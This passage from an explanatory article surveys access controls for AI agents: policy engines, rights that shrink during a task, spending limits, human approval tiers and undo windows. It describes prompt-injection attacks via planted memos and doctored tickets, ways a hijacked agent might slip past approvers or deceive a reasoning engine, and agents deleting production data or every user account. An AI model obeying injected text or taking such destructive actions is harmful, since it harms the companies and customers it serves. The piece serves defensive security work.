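The doctored ticket asked for twelve refunds, and the policy engine would have allowed those on recent orders under $500. An attacker who knows roughly what an agent is allowed to do can ask for that, as the planted memo did in Silverlock's finance example. That task's original scope included the support operation, so a rule that checked only the scope would have let the account history out.

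Jason Meller, a vice president at the password and credential software company 1Password, told Help Net Security that agents often cause danger by faithfully following a request, without anyone having tricked them into disobeying. According to Meller, 1Password's own tests found models almost perfect at recognising phishing, but recognising it didn't make an agent stop mid-task. Similarly, in the tests described earlier, some models acted on a claim they had just called forged.

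### One agent, several users

Under the rules so far, an agent acts for one person or one service, but many companies would like an agent that answers everyone in a team's chat channel. Silverlock gives the example of an agent that works for both Alice, who may see revenue data, and Bob, who may not. The agent summarises a discussion using a source that Alice can open but Bob cannot, and Bob then asks it a question.

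If the agent answers Bob using data it fetched for Alice, it gives him information that the company decided to keep from him. The policy engine has no grounds to block either step. It checked Alice's right to read the source when the agent fetched the data, and Bob's request may not involve a tool call at all, since the data is already in the model's context. The same problem is less visible when the agent saves an answer it prepared for Alice and reuses it for Bob without any check of his right to read the source.

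A safe alternative is to limit the agent to what everyone in the channel may read, which Silverlock calls a conservative common grant. The agent loses access to more documents as the group grows. Suppose ten people can each read 90% of the company's documents, and the gaps in their access are independent. All ten can then read only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the documents. Colleagues on one team usually have similar rights, so the real loss would be smaller, but one newcomer with narrow access is enough to restrict the agent for everybody. The company can also run a separate agent for each person, but those agents would not share the context that made a team agent attractive.

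Silverlock suggests a third direction, in which every retrieved item and stored answer keeps a label showing whose authority the agent used to obtain it. Software would check the labels against the current user's rights before the data enters the model's context and again before the answer goes out. But when a model reads ten labelled documents and writes a paragraph, the paragraph has no label, and Silverlock says enforcement can't rely on the model to carry the labels through. Software could give the paragraph the strictest label of anything in the context, which is safe, but Bob would then get very few answers after Alice had used the agent for a morning. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves the whole problem, and says his own model doesn't either.

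The *CI-Work* figures he cites in this discussion come from tests by Fu and colleagues in which agents worked for one user and wrote to somebody else, not from tests of a shared agent. The results are still relevant to Alice and Bob because they show that models don't reliably judge what a particular reader is allowed to know.

### What companies report

1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American companies in May and June 2026. According to Help Net Security, 47% of the developers had seen an agent take an unintended action after following instructions buried in a web page, document, email or tool output. About four in ten organisations had agents accessing unapproved data, and overall the agents used about twice as much data as people had approved. Close to three quarters of the developers reported some unintended consequence, from inaccurate outputs to data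 leaks.

1Password is building a credential broker, so it benefits from alarming survey answers. The 47% is the share of developers who have seen such an action at least once, not how often tasks go wrong, and some of those actions may have been trivial. The figure for data reached outside approval reflects overly broad permissions, so it overstates the problem that remains once a company has narrowed its credentials. The survey is fair evidence that agents often act on text they should ignore, but weak evidence of how much damage this does.

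It also found little agreement on who is held accountable when an agent causes harm, with 5% of respondents naming the agent itself. Meller thinks responsibility belongs to whoever authorized the agent's access. That seems right, especially for an action-level failure, because authorizing the access was the last decision a person made before the harm.

In a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, only 11% said they automatically block an agent that steps outside its job, according to PYMNTS. Another 38% wait for a person to approve the action, and 24% only log it. Even automatic blocking would not stop a wrong refund from an agent whose job is to issue refunds.

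### How much risk brokering removes

Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after their product took custody of the credentials. Three of these scores came up at the start, for pasted secrets, prompt injection and excessive rights. The full list shows a pattern:

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Key sent to the wrong destination | 20 | 4 |
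| Key found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Misconfigured connection | 9 | 6 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Connection with excessive rights | 20 | 15 |

The scores for the three threats that involve only the disclosure of a key fall to 4. The two threats that involve what an agent does with its access keep the highest scores, because custody of the key doesn't change the rights a service has granted or which actions the agent chooses.

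Each score is the product of two ratings from 1 to 5, one for likelihood and one for impact. The ratings are the developers' own ordinal judgments. A 4 ranks above a 3, but nobody has defined by how much, so a score of 12 doesn't mean about half the risk of a 25. The changes in the ratings are more informative. Lowering one rating by one point, from 4 × 5 to 3 × 5, is enough to take the score for excessive rights from 20 to 15. Pasted secrets started at the maximum, 5 × 5, and reaching 4 from there requires lowering both ratings.

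Kenney and colleagues' numbers don't support their claim that the risks from excessive rights and prompt injection fell least. The risk from prompt injection fell by 13 points, more than the risk from log leaks or misconfiguration. The two threats stand out for how much risk remains.

### Finer attributes and narrower tasks

Much of what has gone wrong so far could be prevented by giving the engine more facts and the agent smaller tasks, so that the engine could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A freeze setting would have let it distinguish the harmful request in Lemkin's case from harmless ones on other days, and a list of paid invoices would let it recognize a second payment. If the harness took the order number from the customer's web form and the rule allowed refunds only on that order, a mistaken refund request for order 1024 instead of 1042 would be denied.

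Claims that a parcel never arrived show the limits and drawbacks of this approach. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 such claims on $40 orders, and 50 are false. That 5% is below the 11% at which denying claims becomes cheaper than paying them, so a rule that can't tell false claims from honest ones should pay them all and lose $2,000. Suppose the shop then adds the carrier's delivery record as an attribute. The record shows a delivery for 45 of the 50 false claims. It also shows one for 95 of the 950 honest claims, because thieves took those parcels or the driver left them next door.

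| Carrier's record | Honest claims | False claims | Share false | Cheaper decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 95 | 45 | 32% | Deny |
| Not delivered | 855 | 5 | 0.6% | Allow |

The new rule stops 45 of the 50 false claims. The shop loses $200 on the other five and spends $475 in staff time on the 95 honest customers it turned away, so its total cost falls from $2,000 to $675. But about two thirds of the denials are wrong. If each wrongly refused customer cost the shop $100 in lost business instead of $5 in staff time, the shop would lose $9,500 to prevent $1,800 in false refunds, and it would do better to ignore the carrier. Whether the finer attribute is worth using depends on what happens to people after the rule refuses them.

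Each extra condition can also block legitimate requests by mistake. If a rule requires ten conditions, and each independently fails for 1% of legitimate requests, the rule blocks about 9.6% of them. In an extreme case, the clinical rules that Mondl and colleagues generated would have blocked nearly every run that tried to write to a patient's record.

Narrower tasks involve a similar trade-off. In Silverlock's example, the finance agent can output only a fixed form with a status and numerical totals after it reads the ledgers. The form has no free-text field, so an injected instruction can't make the agent put the account history in it. But the agent also can't explain why the ledgers disagree, which may be what the finance team most wants to know. Silverlock expects coarse restrictions to block harmless activity along with malicious activity, although he gives no measurements. He also admits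 that data could still leak if an attacker had compromised the approved destination or if the form allowed too much.

Somebody has to decide how narrow each task should be. Silverlock notes that the people who write the rules may grant too much to avoid support requests. He proposes comparing each task's permissions with what its runs used, and letting a person approve changes for future runs. That person can't rely on the records alone, because an unused permission may be needed for a rare recovery, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it seems like a routine need.

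The shop has no other attribute it can add to catch the last five false claims. In each one, the carrier lost track of the parcel, the order is recent, the amount is right, and the customer's message reads like the 855 honest ones. The only difference is that the customer has the parcel, and no system the shop can query records that.

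## Checks and safeguards at the moment of action

The refund on order 1024 went through because the policy engine had only the information in the request. A company can give the engine more information by recording the agent's earlier steps or looking up the current state of whatever the action would change. It can also have a person or a second model review the request. Each of these checks will sometimes let a harmful action through, so the company also needs a way to reverse it.

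### Rights that shrink during a task

A policy engine that evaluates each request separately can let an agent read the customer list and then let it email a supplier. The Trust Ratchet, a mechanism in Silverlock's access model, makes the second decision depend on the first. The policy's author lists protected events, such as fetching a confidential report, and the rights the agent loses when each one occurs. The agent can only lose rights during a task, and regaining one requires a newly authorized task in a separate environment.

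Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's settlement report with two company ledgers every night and posts a summary for the finance team. Its rights last ten minutes, and fetching the report changes them:

| Operation | Before the report arrives | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the processor's report | Allowed | Removed |
| Open a support case with the processor | Allowed | Removed |
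| Read the two ledgers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Post the summary to the finance channel | Allowed | Allowed |

The harness fetches the report but, before adding it to the model's input, stops any work still running under the old rights, while the network controls close open connections to the processor. Every component must then confirm that it has applied the new rights. If a confirmation is late or missing, the model never receives the report. Without this wait, data the agent had read could leave over a connection that was already open. By the time the agent reads the planted memo asking it to attach the account history to a support case, it can no longer open a support case.

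A trusted program enforces the fixed form of the summary. It checks the agent's result, stores it and returns an identifier. The posting tool accepts only that identifier and always posts to the same channel.

Data could leak through a compromised destination or a loose form, and Silverlock warns that it could also leak by a route that neither the harness nor the network controls cover. The ratchet depends on the policy recognising protected data, so a report that nobody had classified as protected wouldn't trigger it. It also doesn't ensure that the summary is true, so the memo could still mislead the agent into reporting that the ledgers agree when they don't.

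Silverlock presents the model as a reference architecture and reports no tests of a working system. The logic seems sound, but the delay the model adds is unknown.

### Limits on totals

To stop the forty refunds of $499, the shop needs a rule that takes earlier events into account. *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) gives such a rule, which forbids an agent to change a business's operating status if a person has changed it within the past hour and the agent's trust score is below 0.8. Software outside the engine calculates both values and puts them in the context.

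The shop could add two conditions to its permit rule for refunds in the same way, again with amounts in cents:

```
context.refundedToday + context.input.amount <= 200000 &&
context.refundsOnTicket < 1
```

The agent may now refund at most $2,000 a day and make one refund per ticket. Four refunds of $499 come to $1,996, so the engine denies the fifth, and the loss falls from $19,960 to $1,996. The daily limit alone would not have stopped the twelve $40 refunds on the doctored ticket, which total only $480, but the one-refund-per-ticket rule stops eleven of them.

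As with the clinical confirmation rules, the handling of missing data matters. Because these conditions are in the permit rule, refunds stop if the program that keeps the totals fails, whereas with a forbid rule they would continue without a limit.

Requests that arrive together can exceed a limit on a running total. Suppose the agent has refunded $1,600 today and asks for two refunds of $300 at once. If the harness looks up the total for both before it records either, the engine calculates $1,900 each time and allows both, for a total of $2,200. The software that keeps the total must therefore reserve the first amount before the engine decides on the second. Silverlock similarly requires that the ratchet's state either be written by only one component at a time or reject any update based on an outdated version.

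The shop should also keep one total for the whole payment account. If each session had its own, an attacker could get another $2,000 by starting a new session. But an attacker could also deliberately use up a shared total and leave honest customers without refunds, and a product recall would have much the same effect. So a request above the limit should go to a person instead of failing outright.

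### Evidence about the current state

The PocketOS agent guessed that the volume it deleted belonged to staging, and nothing checked the guess against Railway's records. OpenKedge, a protocol by He and Yu, makes such a check before any change. The agent proposes an outcome, such as shutting down a server, instead of calling a service's API. The system looks up the resource's current state, applies Cedar rules to it, and approves the proposal, rejects it or refers it to a person. If it approves, it creates a temporary credential for that one action on that one resource.

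He and Yu tested the protocol on their own reference system with simulated scenarios. In one, an agent proposed shutting down an AWS server as unused. The policy engine rejected the proposal because AWS's configuration records showed that other systems depended on the server. In another, an agent proposed shrinking a group of servers during peak traffic, and the engine rejected the proposal based on live traffic data. They also submitted the same 10,000 simultaneous proposals more than once and got identical decisions each time. Evaluating the policy took an average of 11 milliseconds, and the system handled up to 3,200 changes a second.

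In both server scenarios, the system found the deciding fact in the records it consulted. He and Yu mention databases with hidden workloads, and the engine would presumably approve deleting such a database if AWS's records didn't list its workload. They don't report how many legitimate proposals the rules rejected. Their sample rule also gives people limited protection, because an agent with a trust score of 0.8 or more could reverse an operator's change a minute after she made it.

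*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system that can also require documents before an action runs. A rule might allow a change only with an approved change ticket and a rollback plan. The system gives each document a trust score based on features such as its source, age, signature and any contradictions, and accepts only documents that score above a set threshold. Each document must also be of the required type, so many weak documents can't replace a missing ticket.

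The decision follows a fixed order:

1. If any matching rule says deny, the answer is deny.
2. Otherwise, the action goes to a person for review if a rule asks for it, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches.
3. Otherwise, the answer is allow.

Cedar would deny an action that no rule covers, whereas VeriWeave sends it to a person. Human review is more useful for unforeseen work, but only if the reviewers can keep up.

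Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, who are based mainly at the University of Klagenfurt, tested their own system on 60,000 synthetic cases. They included attacks such as outdated documents and forged signatures. The system made the right decision in 98.9% of cases and never allowed an action that it should have reviewed or denied. They then removed one control at a time:

| Control removed | Correct decisions | Cases wrongly allowed |
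|---|---|---|
| Evidence requirement | 71.3% | 28.7% |
| Priority of deny rules | 76.8% | 21.2% |
| Review of unknown actions | 86.0% | 12.8% |
| Human review | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Use of the policy version in force at the time | 91.6% | 6.7% |
| Check for contradictory evidence | 98.8% | 0.1% |

These figures reflect how the researchers built the cases, since the answer key followed the same evidence and review rules as the system. Each control contributed to the results on these cases, but the table doesn't show how often real requests would need it.

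The other test is more informative. Two people independently labelled 150 invented scenarios based on EU and Austrian law and agreed on every one, allowing 80 actions, sending 20 to review and denying 50. VeriWeave, OPA and Cedar each made 120 correct decisions. None wrongly allowed an action, but each sent 30 of the 80 acceptable actions to review. VeriWeave's evidence checks therefore gave it no measurable advantage over the ordinary policy engines here. Gemma 4 31B, a language model, made 146 correct decisions and also wrongly allowed none. Its errors were one unnecessary review and three actions it sent to review instead of denying.

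Zero failures in 70 cases is modest evidence of safety. With no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, or about 4% here. The researchers also didn't run Gemma on their attack cases, so its result doesn't show how it would handle text written to mislead it.

An evidence requirement also fails if the agent can create the evidence. An agent with permission to open and approve change tickets could produce a genuine, signed and current ticket for any action. The evidence has to come from systems the agent can't write to.

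### Asking a person

Hartman's CB4A draft sorts requests for credentials into three approval tiers:

| Tier | Requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-risk, authorized in advance and normal for this agent | Software approves in under 10 milliseconds |
| 2 | Moderate risk, or unusual for this agent | A person answers a notification within five minutes by default, or the request fails |
| 3 | High-risk, destructive or administrative | A person approves and also passes a strong authentication check |

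Tier 3 requires FIDO2, a standard in which a device such as a security key signs a challenge for one website. Hartman rules out codes sent by text message or generated by an app, which an attacker can trick a person into handing over. The check establishes who approved the request, but not whether they understood it.

Approval requests must go to somebody who knows the agent's work, such as the team that owns the agent, instead of a general queue. Hartman's table of routes includes passing an unanswered request to a manager, but under his description of Tier 2 the request is denied after the timeout, so a company would have to choose between them. CB4A's core version includes neither human approval nor the emergency procedure.

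The approver has little information that the policy engine lacked, apart from the agent's justification. If an agent requests a $40 refund on order 1024 with the explanation "customer charged twice", but the customer's ticket is about order 1042, a manager who sees only the request has little chance of spotting the mistake. She could spot it at once if the harness also displayed the order number from the ticket. The information shown to the approver probably matters more than how she logs in.

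The person approving an agent's request also needs to approve the exact action. If the service can't limit a token to one resource, she might approve deleting a staging volume and the agent could use the token to delete a production one. Silverlock's approvals specify a fixed resource, scope and lifetime, and can't add rights that the task didn't start with.

Hartman rates approval bypass and fatigue together as a high-severity threat. A hijacked agent might word its requests so that they fall into Tier 1. Perhaps more often, people see so many legitimate requests that they start approving them without reading. An agent can make hundreds of calls in one task, and reviewing 300 calls at ten seconds each would take a person 50 minutes. If one call in 2,000 were harmful, the reviewer would see 1,999 harmless calls for each one that should be stopped.

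Hartman suggests four countermeasures:

- The broker limits how many approval requests each agent can send in a given period.
- It flags changes in the pattern of requests.
- After a set number of approvals in a row, the approver has to take a break.
- From time to time, it presents a harmless request as a suspicious one to test whether the approver is paying attention.

The last of these can show that a person approves everything, but not whether they would notice a harmful request that looks ordinary, which is the harder problem. Hartman accepts that technical controls can't fully solve the human side, and he doesn't report trying the countermeasures.

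Silverlock would ask people for approval far less often. He compares constant approvals with User Account Control, the Windows feature that asked users to confirm so many actions that they stopped reading the prompts. In his model, software allows actions within the task's limits and denies those outside them. People decide only when somebody creates or changes a task template, or when a high-risk action within the limits needs release. A person can't restore rights that the Trust Ratchet has removed, even if an agent that has read a malicious memo persuades them to try.

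This seems right for most actions, but it makes correct templates more important, because a mistake in a template affects every later run, while a careless approval affects one action. The Klagenfurt results also suggest that keeping approvals rare takes work, since the policies in that test sent 30 of 80 acceptable actions to a person.

### A reasoning engine behind each decision

A model could judge far more requests than a person can. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's plan to use one this way. The plan extends BeyondCorp, Google's 2014 security model, which gives no special trust to requests from inside the company network. Fixed rules set minimum requirements for every request. Beyond those, an AI reasoning engine assesses whether a particular action is safe, given what the company knows about the user, the agent and the data, and returns allow, deny or challenge.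 A challenge might require the user to touch a security key, explain the request or get approval from the data's owner.

In an example from Beyond Zero, an agent called SalesGenie may read sales reports but tries to open a confidential strategy document. The older checks allow this because the agent and the user who prompted it both have valid identities and may read sales reports. Beyond Zero also considers that the user handles only financial services accounts in the Northeast and has recently tried to open other unrelated material. The document has the highest confidentiality label, and a policy requires a matching work assignment. The user must therefore confirm that she intended the request and get approval from the team that owns the document. If she fails to do so, a slower analysis of her recent activity can lead the system to cut off her access.

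The engine has little time for each request, so AI models do much of the work in advance. They read personnel and project records to determine who works on what, and they label documents by sensitivity. In the SalesGenie example, an ordinary rule applied to those labels triggers the challenge. Much of Beyond Zero thus produces more detailed attributes for a policy engine, and only the slower analysis looks like a model judging a situation as a whole.

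The main objection is that an attacker can write some of what the engine reads. Silverlock accepts that a model's estimate of intent can inform a decision, but warns that attackers can influence the estimate with the same text they use to steer the agent. Beyond Zero takes in logs of agents' prompts, plans and tool calls, where a planted instruction would appear. In one of its possible challenges, software compares a person's written justification with the document's contents. If a hijacked agent could answer that challenge, its words would influence the decision, which CB4A forbids.

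The harm from a deceived engine depends on what it is allowed to do. If it can only add challenges, an attacker who deceives it still faces the fixed rules. But Valente and Zalewski also expect it to waive security key checks that seem unnecessary, and they describe access that can grow as well as shrink. An attacker who deceived that kind of engine could remove a protection. A company would be safer letting the engine only tighten access, but most decisions to cut somebody off would be automatic, so planted text might get an honest employee locked out.

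Critics have focused on unpredictability instead. InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* (2026) quotes a Hacker News commenter who calls non-deterministic access controls "a terrible idea". This objection seems weaker, because a predictable model could be just as easy to deceive. But practitioners are right that a model's judgments are harder to test and audit than a written rule.

Gemma's 146 correct decisions are some evidence that a model can judge context better than coarse rules. Gemma took an average of 1.34 seconds per decision, compared with 8.56 milliseconds for Cedar, although the two ran on different setups. This difference in speed helps explain why Google does so much of the reasoning beforehand.

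There is no comparable evidence for Beyond Zero. The paper sets out a vision and reports no tests. Google's *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) reports that early internal deployments have improved the detection of access abuse, but gives no figures. InfoQ quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design company Canva, who calls the paper aspirational and notes that some of its components don't exist yet. Firas Durri, another practitioner InfoQ quotes, argues that preparing for agents means making software easier to audit and its actions easier to reverse.

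### Actions that somebody can undo

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour undo period to deletions through the API. Abdelwahab explains that Railway now also delays deleting the backups. For tokens, Railway promised only to review how it presents their access levels.

A delay works only if somebody notices in time. Crane noticed immediately because his customers couldn't work. If an agent deleted a rarely used archive at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the deletion would become permanent at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anybody was back at work. The agent must also not have permission to end the delay early, or it could make its own mistake permanent.

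The delay also covers only volume deletion. In the Railway support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked for help after a database command deleted a group of tables and everything that depended on them. The volume still existed, so there was no volume deletion to undo. A reply explained that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or scheduled backups. An agent with an ordinary database connection can run the same command, so a company that relies on the 48-hour window has to protect the data inside the volume separately.

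Railway's *Backups* describes schedules that would help. Daily backups last 6 days, weekly ones 27 days and monthly ones 89 days. Suppose an agent corrupts some customer records and nobody notices for ten days. Every daily backup from before the mistake has expired, but a weekly one should survive, perhaps a week older than the mistake. After 100 days, none would be left. The documentation also warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and that customers can restore a backup only into the same project and environment. A company therefore needs at least one copy elsewhere, under a credential that the agent can't obtain. After the PocketOS case, one Railway customer added a further backup to the standard ones, as he explained in sungkhum's support thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*

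An agent can destroy a company's ability to recover from the agent's mistakes. ZITADEL describes a team that gave an agent a service account with broad permissions in its identity system so that the agent could manage users. The agent deleted every user, including the administrator, so nobody could log in to repair the damage. ZITADEL sells identity software and doesn't name the team, so this is only an anecdote, but a company can easily check whether it faces the same risk. It can also keep an emergency administrator account that no agent has the right to change.

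Previews can catch a mistake before it happens. Railway's dashboard collects proposed changes and shows a person the differences before they take effect. This gives an approver better information than an agent's justification, because the platform works out the differences from the real system. A preview of the PocketOS deletion could have shown that the volume belonged to production, even if the agent believed otherwise. But the agent's direct API request skipped this step, so platforms need to apply previews to every way of making a change.

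The shop can delay actions that can't be undone. It can't recall a customer list that has reached an attacker's server, or make a customer forget an address she has read in an email. If outgoing emails waited ten minutes, staff could cancel a batch that an alarm had flagged, though replies would be slower. A refund could wait overnight, giving the shop time to compare the day's refunds with the day's tickets and cancel the one on order 1024.
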